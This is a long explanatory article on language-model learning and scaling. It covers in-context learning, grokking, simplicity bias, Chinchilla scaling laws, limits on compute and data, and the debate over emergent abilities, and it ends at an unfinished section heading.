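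Natural language is bursty, meaning that a rare word such as "Dursley" appears many times on one page and then not at all in the next thousand books. Chan and colleagues found in 2022 that burstiness in the training text affects whether in-context learning emerges. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) adds that induction heads emerge more slowly when contexts are longer, and suggests that bursts may help by shortening the distance between related items.

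### The Bayesian account and a test of it

Copying "leys" is one thing, but picking up a rule from examples seems to need something more. One account treats it as Bayesian inference. The training text contains many implicit tasks, and the model learns roughly how common each one is. A prompt then provides evidence about which task is at hand:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

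The sum includes all the tasks. Suppose a prompt begins "2 → 4". The rule could be doubling, squaring or adding two, and the model would weight each by how often it occurs in the training data. If the next example is "3 → 9", only squaring fits both examples. On this account, in-context learning selects among known tasks, and a model could not learn a task that its training had given zero probability.

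Raventós, Paul and colleagues tested this in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), using a setting where they could calculate the right answers. Each task was a hidden list of eight weights. A prompt gave up to 16 examples, each with eight random numbers and their weighted sum plus noise, and a small transformer had to predict each sum. The researchers varied the number of different tasks used in training but kept the number of training sequences at 128 million.

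They compared its predictions with two formulas. The first averages the training tasks, counting a task more heavily the better it fits the examples in the prompt. This is the best predictor for the training tasks and exactly what the Bayesian account predicts. The second, ridge regression, estimates the weights directly from the examples and is the best predictor when the weights can be any values drawn from a bell curve.

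With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the first formula and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. The effect of further training on the same tasks changed somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below that threshold, further training moved the transformer towards the first formula, while above it, the transformer got better at tasks it had never seen. In the latter case, it did slightly worse on its training objective than the first formula would have, so a perfect optimiser would have produced a less general model.

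Adding layers or making them wider raised the threshold, presumably because a larger network can hold more separate tasks. This suggests that a bigger network is not always more general. Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks weights a little at each training step, lowered the threshold.

Raventós and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference over the training tasks cannot fully explain in-context learning. But ridge regression is also Bayesian, with a smooth prior over all possible tasks rather than one limited to the tasks in the training data. Most of the Bayesian account could therefore survive if the transformer learned a broader prior than its data strictly justified, but this would not explain where that prior came from.

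The threshold applies to an 8-layer transformer and one family of tasks. It's hard to say what counts as a single task in web text, so the number can't be applied to a language model.

### Why networks that can memorise also generalise

The same puzzle arises for neural networks in general. Zhang and colleagues showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) that large networks can memorise every training example. They took CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes such as cats and trucks, and replaced the training labels with random ones. Standard networks with their usual training settings still learned every label, but they were wrong on 90% of test images, no better than guessing. The same networks did well on new images when they were trained on the true labels.

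Classical learning theory guarantees that test error will be close to training error if the class of functions available to the learner is limited enough. Networks that can fit any labels at all don't meet this condition. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that the experiment doesn't contradict the theory, because the guarantee doesn't apply to these networks. The usual restraints on training don't explain the result either, since the networks did only slightly worse on new images when Zhang and colleagues switched off weight decay and two similar techniques.

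Even a neural network trained on randomly labeled images learns something about the images. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that this training sometimes helped a network learn new labels for other images later, and sometimes made it harder.

A related surprise is double descent, in which error on new data falls as models grow, then rises, then falls again. Textbooks explain the first fall and the rise as a trade-off, because a larger model can capture more of the real pattern but eventually also fits the noise. In 2019 Belkin and colleagues increased model size well beyond the point where the models fit the training data perfectly, and error on new data fell again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

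A linear model partly shows why. With exactly as many parameters as data points, there is usually only one perfect fit, and its weights may have to be very large to match every noisy point. With more parameters, there are infinitely many perfect fits, and the training method determines which one the model reaches. For example, if the only data point requires w₁ + w₂ = 2, the weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (100, −98) all fit it perfectly. Gradient descent starting from (0, 0) changes both weights equally and stops at (1, 1), the perfect fit with the smallest weights. Small weights usually make predictions on new data steadier.

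Pretraining a language model differs from both of these experiments. An image classifier goes through the same pictures many times, whereas a language model sees most of its text once or a few times. Llama 3.1 405B had about 37 training tokens for each parameter, so it had much less room to memorise than a typical image classifier. Gwern argues that this limit eventually favours learning real skills over memorising. A table of all sums of two two-digit numbers has fewer than 10,000 entries, which a large network can store. For ten-digit numbers, the table would need nearly 10²⁰ entries. As the numbers get longer, learning to add eventually takes less of the network's capacity than storing the table.

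### Grokking and the modular-addition circuit

Researchers have seen very small networks switch from memorising answers to calculating them. In 2022 a group at OpenAI trained small transformers on arithmetic with a fixed set of numbers that wraps around like the hours on a clock. One network learned the half of the problems it was trained on within about a thousand steps, but needed close to a million to get the other half right. For most of that time, it appeared to have only memorised the answers. The researchers called the late improvement grokking.

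Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 what one such network was doing. It was a one-layer transformer that added numbers modulo 113, so that 60 + 70 gives 17, and it trained on about 30% of all possible pairs. The network had learned to treat numbers as angles:

1. It represents each number a by the sine and cosine of an angle, 2πka/113, for a handful of different whole numbers k.
2. It combines the values for a and b using the school identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, which gives the cosine and, with its partner identity, the sine of the angle for a + b. A full turn brings an angle back to where it started, so the wrapping around happens automatically.
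3. For each possible answer c, it computes a score from cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). The score is highest when c is the correct answer, and adding up the scores for several values of k makes the correct answer stand out from its neighbours.

The network learned to use trigonometry without being programmed to. The circuit formed gradually, well before test accuracy jumped. The jump came once weight decay had removed most of the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the circuit's output. Gradual changes in the weights can therefore cause a sudden change in a score.

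Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that nobody can derive a deep network's abilities analytically from the activity of its neurons. Modular addition is a counterexample, at least after the fact, because researchers explained a trained network's ability to do it from the weights. That took a lot of work, though, even for a one-layer network with a single skill, and Havlík's description still fits most of what large models do.

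Some evidence suggests that larger models use similar methods. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters represent numbers partly as positions on circles and add them by combining angles. The same year, Anthropic found that its Claude 3.5 Haiku model added 36 and 59 along two paths, one estimating the size of the answer and the other working out the last digit. Neither study followed the skill through training, so they don't establish that large models learn arithmetic by grokking.

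### A bias towards simple functions

A popular explanation for this is that large networks tend to learn the simpler of the many functions that fit their data. Wilson (2025) makes this case most confidently in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. He calls the tendency a soft inductive bias, meaning that the model can represent almost anything but uses complicated solutions only when simpler ones don't fit the data.

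Wilson's main example is a polynomial with powers of x up to 150 and a penalty that grows with the power. If the data lie on a straight line, the fitted curve is a straight line, because higher powers would increase the penalty without improving the fit. If the data are pure noise, the polynomial can still fit every point. It therefore behaves much like the neural networks in the random-label experiment. Wilson also cites double descent in linear models, which physicists described as early as 1989, and studies that find grokking in linear models.

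He backs this up with a theorem that has been in textbooks for years. In one form, with at least 95% probability,

true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n)

where n is the number of training examples and K is the length, in bits, of the shortest description of the trained model, given its architecture. The number of parameters does not appear. Take a network that fits the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images perfectly. If its description takes 2,000 bits, its true error is at most about 12%. If the labels are random, the description has to contain them all somehow, at about 3.3 bits each, so K is at least 166,000. The limit on the error is then 107%, which is no guarantee at all. The formula separates the two cases that defeated the older theory.

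Wilson cites one such bound that puts the error of a CIFAR-10 classifier with millions of parameters at no more than 16.6%, and others that give meaningful limits for language models with billions of parameters. He also cites evidence that, after training, larger networks can be compressed into smaller files than smaller networks can, which would help explain the second descent.

The preference for simple solutions doesn't seem to depend much on the details of gradient descent. In one experiment that Wilson describes, researchers drew weights at random until they found a set with low training loss, and the resulting networks did about as well on new data as networks trained with gradient descent. He thinks this is because simple solutions take up far more of the space of possible weights than complicated ones, so almost any search will find them first. Gradient descent is mainly needed to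 make the search fast enough to be practical.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the word "simple". A function with a short description in one language can have a long description in another. The number of parameters isn't a reliable measure of simplicity either, since the sine curves sin(αx) have only one parameter but can fit arbitrarily complicated labels. In their view, classical theory proves results about limited classes of functions, and nobody has proved that an individual function generalises because it is simple.

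The theorem that Wilson uses largely fits their point, though it may look like a refutation. It holds for any description language chosen before seeing the data, even one that gives short codes to complicated functions. It works because the number of short codes is limited, so only a limited number of functions can have them. The guarantee is useful only if the language also gives short codes to the functions that fit real data. Wilson thinks that real data and neural networks share a bias towards functions with short programs. That is plausible, and the bounds are evidence for it, but the theorem can't prove it because it's a claim about the world.

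Wilson's explanation is incomplete even if it is right. He calls it an open question why larger networks have a stronger bias toward simplicity. The classical bounds also assume that new examples come from the same source as the training data, so a guarantee about ordinary web text provides little assurance about a kind of problem that rarely appears there.

The preference for simplicity also isn't unique to neural networks. Wilson's polynomial has it too, so it can't by itself explain abilities such as conversation. Wilson thinks the main difference is that networks learn what counts as similar. Two photographs of different people turned to the same angle may have almost no pixels in common, but a network trained to estimate the angle places them close together in its deeper layers. Other methods can learn similarity too, but neural networks do it unusually efficiently, and he says it isn't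 entirely clear why. In-context learning is another of his exceptions. A language model trained only to continue text can forecast a series of numbers about as well as some systems built for the purpose, and he calls this breadth unprecedented.

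## How loss falls with scale, and how far compute and data can grow

The formula that Gwern used in 2020 relates loss to training compute alone. But developers also have to decide how to spend the compute, since the budget for a large model trained on a little text would also pay for a small model trained on a lot. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted a formula that covers both choices:

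L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants the researchers chose to fit their measurements.

E is the loss that remains however good the model gets, because the preceding text doesn't fully determine whether a writer will choose "sofa" or "couch". A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow.

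The team then trained Chinchilla, the model that Delétang and colleagues later used as a compressor, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. With the published constants, its loss should be

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.94

The size term contributes about 0.08 and the data term about 0.16. If the developers had ten times the compute and split it evenly between parameters and tokens, each would grow by √10, or about 3.2 times, and the loss would fall to about 1.86. This small drop means the model would typically give the true next token about 7% more probability than before, for example 43% instead of 40%.

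These constants turned out to be wrong. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data points from a graph in the original paper and fitted the formula again. They also noticed that Hoffmann's margins of error were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs. The corrected constants give:

| Constants | Floor | Loss above the floor, Chinchilla | Total | Loss above the floor, ten times the compute | Total |
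|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.690 | 0.247 | 1.937 | 0.175 | 1.865 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.157 | 1.974 | 0.104 | 1.921 |

The higher floor matters most because it leaves less loss for scaling to remove. On the corrected figures, scaling up Chinchilla could lower its loss by at most 0.157, about a third less than the original figures implied. Nobody has measured the floor directly, so all these estimates depend on extending the curve far beyond the data.

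### What each improvement costs

If a developer always splits compute optimally, the loss above the floor is a power law in compute. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) gives the exponent as −ab/(a + b), which is about −0.15 with Hoffmann's constants and −0.18 with the corrected ones. Halving the loss above the floor therefore takes roughly 90 times as much compute with Hoffmann's constants and 50 times as much with the corrected ones. With the corrected constants, the next halving takes another factor of 50 and removes half as much loss.

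Diminishing returns are part of the scaling law, so running into them doesn't mean the law is failing. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* questions how impressive the gains from scaling are, given how much compute they require. Under Gwern's formula, which assumes no floor on the loss, halving the total loss would take nearly two million times the compute. But learning a rare skill such as addition barely lowers the average loss, so we can't judge whether the spending was worthwhile from the compute needed to reduce the loss.

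### Larger models or more text

An earlier OpenAI paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020), found that loss followed a power law in each of parameters, data and compute, as long as the other two were not limiting performance. The trends covered more than six orders of magnitude. The paper concluded that developers should spend most of any extra compute on a larger model and stop training well before the loss levelled off.

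"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended increasing training data only in proportion to compute to the power 0.27. With 100 times the compute, a developer would use about 3.5 times as much text and a model 29 times as large. For the same increase in compute, Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both about tenfold.

DeepMind tested this against its Gopher model, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same compute, but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on nearly five times as much text. It did better on most tasks and beat Gopher by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, so DeepMind got a better model just by dividing its compute differently between parameters and data.

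Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement on how Kaplan's team at OpenAI had lowered the learning rate during training. Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced both results in 2024 and found other causes. Kaplan's team had left out the compute used by the network's output layer, which is a large share of the total in a small model. They had also made the warm-up, the opening phase of training when the learning rate is low, too long, and had not adjusted other training settings to each model's size.

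Small errors like these distort the slope that a developer then extends to models thousands of times larger. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce, and unreliable when they came from small models. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, warns that "bigger is better" leaves out a huge number of details that people mostly learn by training models. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that mistakes also waste more compute at larger scales, where each unit of improvement already takes more.

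Extrapolation can still work very well when a company keeps its training recipe fixed. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models, some trained with 10,000 times less compute.

### Why the curve might be a power law

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why loss follows a power law, since nothing about gradient descent obviously requires it to. The explanations differ on what would change the slope.

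Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan (2020) start from the dimension of the data, d, which is the number of independent ways examples can vary. If a network learns a smooth function by dividing the space of examples into patches and using a simple approximation in each, halving the width of the patches takes twice as many patches on a line, four times as many on a flat surface, and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. From this they derive an exponent of about 4/d for model size. An exponent of a third would mean 12 dimensions, and halving the part of the loss that depends on model size would take eight times as many parameters. With 50 dimensions, it would take almost 6,000 times as many.

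Their theory predicts that the slope depends mainly on the data, so a better network design would lower the curve without making it steeper. The theory worked well for small networks that learned to imitate other networks, where the researchers could set the data's dimension. It is harder to test on text, because the researchers had to estimate the text's dimension from the model's internal activity.

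Eric Michaud and colleagues (2023) suggest instead that a model learns many separate skills, starting with those needed most often. Suppose the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+a). A model with room for only n skills then has a remaining loss proportional to 1/n^a, because it hasn't learned the rarer ones. If a = 0.34, learning ten times as many skills cuts this loss by a bit more than half.

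The account predicts that each skill can appear abruptly even though the total loss falls smoothly. Michaud and colleagues saw this in small networks trained on a mixture of yes-or-no puzzles, some much more common than others. The account also predicts that the two exponents are related by b = a/(1 + a), because a model needs to see a rare skill several times to learn it. Hoffmann's a of 0.34 gives a predicted b of 0.25, close to the published 0.28. This agreement may have been an accident, because Besiroglu's corrected constants give a predicted b of 0.26 and a fitted b of 0.37.

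Yizhou Liu and colleagues (2025) trace the power law to superposition. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the model's width is the length of that list. Models seem to represent many more features than the list has numbers, so they store features in superposition, as overlapping directions that interfere with each other. Two random directions in a space with m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference, almost regardless of how common the different features are.

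The researchers found that loss was roughly proportional to 1/width in several families of openly available language models. If depth grows in proportion to width, the number of parameters grows as the cube of the width, so the exponent for parameters should be about a third, close to the fitted 0.34 or 0.35. The other two explanations can give the same exponent, but only with a suitable choice of dimension or distribution of skills.

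Superposition is therefore the most convincing account of the size term, though it doesn't explain the data term. It also implies that extra width would stop helping once every useful feature had its own direction. The explanations could all be partly right. None is established well enough to predict where the curve will bend, so the case for extrapolating it rests mostly on how long it has held.

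### Compute, power, money and chips

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, puts the growth of the largest training systems at about 3.55-fold a year, or 160-fold in four years. The latest system in that estimate is OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, with 400,000 to 500,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. It could train a model with about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, about 110 times as many as Llama 3.1 405B used.

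Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, reaching the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. If the compute for a single training run grows four- to fivefold a year, the biggest runs are taking an ever larger share of that capacity, which can't continue indefinitely.

Most of the growth in compute comes from higher spending. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, the compute a dollar buys has improved by about 1.4 times a year. Growth of 3.55 times a year therefore requires spending on the largest system to rise about 2.5 times a year. A system with 100,000 H100s cost $4 billion to $5 billion. Four more years of the same growth would bring the cost of a single system to about $175 billion, and another four years to nearly $7 trillion. If spending stopped rising, compute would still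 grow by 1.4 times a year, but a tenfold increase would take almost seven years instead of less than two.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, 77% more than the year before (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). That total covers far more than training systems, but its 1.77-fold growth is already below the 2.5-fold growth that the largest systems would need. Spending on those systems could keep up for a while by taking a bigger share of the budget.

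Stanford HAI estimates that AI data centres could draw 29.6 gigawatts by the end of 2025, more than twice as much as a year earlier and close to New York state's peak demand. Chips use only 40% of this, and cooling and networking use most of the rest. The best chips do about ten times as much computation per watt as they did a decade ago, but models have grown much faster. Some recent models needed more than 100 megawatts during training, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists xAI's Colossus 2 data centre at about 946 megawatts. Local opposition could slow new construction. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

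Spending more can't quickly fix a shortage of chips, because new factories take years to build. TSMC makes almost all leading AI chips, mainly in Taiwan, so a disruption there would affect nearly every AI developer at once. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the fast memory those chips require.

In 2024 Epoch AI looked at power, chips, data and the delays in moving signals between chips, and concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. Power and chip production were the tightest limits. A run of that size is about 50 times what the Abilene system could do. On the corrected constants, a 50-fold increase in compute halves the loss above the floor only once.

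### How much text there is

The optimal amount of training text grows with compute. Besiroglu's constants imply that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used, while Hoffmann's published constants imply several times more. If the 20-token ratio holds at larger scales, the optimal amount of text is about 115 trillion tokens for a run of 4 × 10²⁷ operations and about 800 trillion for a run of 2 × 10²⁹.

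Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens (range 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion). They projected that developers would use it all between 2026 and 2032. Some researchers say developers already have, and call this "peak data".

Developers could reach the data limit sooner if they train smaller models for longer to reduce inference costs. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. The forum post also predicts a data limit for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights on each token.

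But developers can use the same text more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained about 400 models in 2023, with up to 9 billion parameters, to measure what repeated text is worth. Their formula for the equivalent amount of new text is

D′ = U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))]

where U is the amount of unique text and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. Four passes are worth about 3.7 times the unique text, nearly as good as having four times as much. Forty passes are worth only about 15 times as much, and no number of passes gets beyond 16.4. On this formula, three passes through 300 trillion tokens would cover the 800 trillion that Epoch AI's 2030 run would need. That is a long extrapolation, since Muennighoff's largest models trained on fewer than a trillion tokens, but it makes a sudden stop in 2030 seem unlikely.

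Repetition also makes Hoffmann's formula less accurate. The formula implies that a bigger model never does worse, but a bigger model can do worse when it trains on a small dataset so many times that it memorises the data. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a replacement for limited data and tests it on nine sets of results, ranging from handwritten digits to language models.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues fixed the training text at 200 million tokens and asked how low the loss could go with unlimited compute. The usual approach of making more passes over the text and adding parameters eventually made the models overfit. With weight decay about 30 times stronger than normal, loss kept falling as the models grew. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions lowered it further. The researchers estimated that their best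 method could match the standard one with about a fifth of the data.

A single model an eighth of the size, trained to imitate the group, kept 83% of the benefit from averaging, so the whole group did not have to be run afterwards. This is encouraging evidence that plentiful compute can partly replace scarce text. But 200 million tokens is less than a millionth of the estimated public stock, and the claim that the saving persists at larger scales rests on another fitted curve.

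Better selection of text also helps. Stanford HAI's example is Olmo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, which put great effort into removing duplicates and choosing good text. HAI says Olmo performs comparably to Grok 4, a model nearly 90 times larger, on several benchmarks. That seems generous for the one benchmark HAI plots, a high-school mathematics competition. Olmo scored 78.1% and Grok 4 scored 92.7%, so Olmo got three times as many questions wrong. Olmo's developers also used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, so the score can't be credited to curation alone.

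### Synthetic data

Another possible source of training data is text written by models. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before, and the text deteriorated over the generations, losing rare content first. Later work found that developers can avoid this deterioration by keeping real data in the mixture, although adding synthetic text did not necessarily improve the model.

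In 2026, Stanford HAI still found no definitive evidence that synthetic text can make up for a shortage of real text in pretraining. Mixing the two can speed up training, sometimes by five to ten times, but the resulting models are no better than those trained on real data. Training only on synthetic data has worked for small models and narrow tasks such as classification and code generation. SynthLLM, a family of models trained entirely on synthetic data, did well but fell short of the leading models.

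The evidence for synthetic data is much more favourable after pretraining, where it has helped with instruction tuning, long documents and reasoning. This difference makes sense because text a model generates for its own training adds no new facts about the world, but training on it can improve how the model uses the facts it has already learned. Using a program to reject wrong answers does add information, which is partly why synthetic data works so well for mathematics and code.

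Developers may also use synthetic text unintentionally. HAI cites an estimate by the company Graphite that AI has written more than half of newly published online content since January 2025. New web pages may therefore add less human text than one would expect from their number. Some publishers now sell access to their text. The New York Times, for example, licensed its articles to Amazon in 2025.

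### The claim that scaling is running out

People who say this may mean that loss has stopped following the curve, that it still follows the curve but each step costs too much, or that compute and text can't keep growing. The most prominent version of the claim came in November 2026 from the AI100 study, a Stanford project in which an expert panel assesses the field every five years. The panel credits scaling with the main advances in generative AI since 2021 but finds it "running into data and compute constraints" (quoted in Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). According to Constantin, the panel thinks that new high-quality data is getting scarce and that compute for the leading models costs too much. It expects more from better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning.

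This argument is about inputs and costs, and the panel does not claim that loss has stopped following the scaling curve. The argument is stronger for text than for compute, which is clearly still growing. The same report calls investment in AI infrastructure unprecedented in scale and speed. The panel also writes that AI "is not yet paying its way", which is a good reason to think that investors might eventually stop funding it. Still, its members think the next five years will be as surprising as the last five if the current pace continues.

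Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who sat on the panel, makes a more radical case in her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, arguing that the link between training compute and performance has become highly uncertain. Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B, each with less than a twentieth of the larger model's parameters. She finds the same trend across two years of entries on a public leaderboard. She attributes much of the progress to techniques that add little training compute, such as instruction tuning and chain-of-thought reasoning. She had already asked whether bigger is always better in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024).

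Training compute depends on the amount of data as well as the number of parameters, and small models often train on far more text. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. Falcon still used about five times as much compute, and the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a lower loss for it, 1.93 compared with 2.02 for Llama. Hooker is therefore right that better data and methods must have made up the difference.

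But Falcon came out in 2023 and Llama 3 in 2024, so the comparison mixes a difference in size with a year of better methods. When Meta trained larger models with the Llama 3 recipe, they outperformed the 8-billion-parameter one. The evidence shows that a good recipe can outweigh much more compute, but not that extra compute stopped helping developers who already had one.

Hooker's objection to the laws themselves is harder to answer. She points out that they reliably predict only pretraining loss, while results on actual tasks are "murky or inconsistent" (quoted in Dubach, 2026, *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*). In 2020, Gwern likewise could forecast the loss of larger models but not their abilities.

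Dubach also reports the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's view that GPT-5 was only a marginal improvement on GPT-4, while the leaps between earlier versions were obvious. This isn't good evidence of weakening returns to pretraining, because OpenAI doesn't seem to have scaled up GPT-5's pretraining in the usual way. The newsletter Transformer reported Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

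Transformer's article attributes the pause to two temporary causes. Companies had to wait for new data centres, and in the meantime researchers found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Researchers at Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to return to the old trend. Outsiders can't easily check such predictions, since the leading companies have mostly stopped publishing how large their models are, how much data they train them on and how long training takes.

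Longer reasoning does not seem to replace pretraining either. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares models given the same token budget for their answers. Models with more training compute scored higher at every budget, including on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Newer models tend to be trained with both more compute and better methods, so some of this advantage may come from the methods.

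To show that the law itself had failed, a developer would have to train a series of models with one recipe, subtract the floor from their losses and plot the results against compute on logarithmic axes. The points would form a straight line if the power law held and bend upwards if it failed. No leading company has published results showing such a bend. The Information and Bloomberg reported in late 2024 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had been disappointed by their newest base models, but people who had hoped for more than a small fall in loss would be disappointed even if the law held. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. It also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks the field is returning to an age of research, "just with big computers".

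## Why a small fall in loss can bring a sudden new ability

Training a version of Chinchilla with ten times as many parameters on ten times as much text would take about 100 times the compute. Using the corrected constants, its loss would fall from 1.97 to 1.89, or about 4%. It seems odd that such a small drop could turn a model that fails at a task into one that does it well.

This reasoning is mistaken, according to Arora and Goyal (2023) in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, because most of the loss is the floor, which no model can remove. A model's misunderstandings add to the loss above the floor, and that part falls by more than half. For example, when a sentence says that councilmen refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, people know at once that "they" means the councilmen. A model that gives the two readings equal probability has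 a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, on a question about it, all of it above the floor. Chinchilla's average loss above the floor is only about 0.16 per token, so a model can't get much below that average while making many mistakes of this kind.

### Abilities that smaller models lacked

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and gives dozens of examples.

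"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" plots scores on arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers against training compute. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations, in the version with 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models did not improve until 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters.

A second curve shows scores on Word in Context, the test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, and neither did Chinchilla, even when trained with about 5 × 10²³ operations. OpenAI's researchers suspected that GPT-3's architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. But Google's PaLM, which had the usual one-directional design, beat chance with 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations and 540 billion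 parameters. This is closer to a documented surprise than most examples, because OpenAI's researchers had already published a different explanation for the failure.

The compute needed for an ability also depends on how the model is trained. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters succeeded where GPT-3 and a larger LaMDA model were close to guessing. Some techniques also help only above a certain scale. In one experiment, instruction tuning hurt the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only much larger ones, although other researchers soon got it to work with 11 billion. Chain-of-thought prompting beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with at least about 10²³ operations, so a developer who had tested it only on small models would probably have dropped it.

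The curves have few points. The second-largest PaLM model used about an eighth as much compute as the largest, so we can't tell from the results whether ability jumped or climbed steadily between the two.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that many of the jumps come from how researchers score answers. An arithmetic test usually gives credit only if every digit is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets a five-token answer right with probability p⁵.

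The table below uses invented losses that halve each time the model grows tenfold. The probability of the right token is e^(−loss).

| Relative model size | Loss per token | Chance that a token is right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 20% | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 45% | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 67% | 14% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 82% | 37% | 0.9 |
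| 10,000 | 0.10 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |

On a test with 50 questions, the first two models would probably score 0 or 1, and the ability would seem to appear with the third. But the number of wrong tokens falls steadily from the start. Longer answers exaggerate the effect. If an answer needs ten correct steps, a model that gets each step right 80%, 90%, 95% or 99% of the time will get the whole answer right 11%, 35%, 60% or 90% of the time.

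The researchers tested this on four GPT-3 models, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. The ability seemed to appear suddenly when only exact answers counted as correct, but performance improved smoothly when the researchers counted how many tokens were wrong in the same outputs. They also wrote more test questions and found that even the smallest model got exact answers more often than chance. Still, the evidence for smooth improvement comes from only four models, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest.

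"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring methods, exact match and multiple-choice grading, which gives a point only if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. Both are very common ways to score a language model, so some of this concentration would have appeared anyway. A more convincing test produced an apparent jump by changing the scoring. The researchers trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell steadily as the networks grew. When they counted only the images reconstructed to within a fixed error, the ability seemed to arrive all at once.

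Wei and colleagues had already noticed that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved among small models whose scores stayed flat. But they thought scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appear on multiple-choice tests, where errors can't build up over a long answer.

Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". He and his coauthors were more careful in the paper, where they wrote that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages but that language models might still have real ones. Other scientists told Quanta Magazine that the work does not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

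Exact match can also be the right measure of a model's usefulness, since a shopkeeper can't do much with a total that has only four of its five digits right. But it is a poor measure for forecasting, because it hides progress until a model is nearly good enough.

### A threshold that smooth measures did not remove

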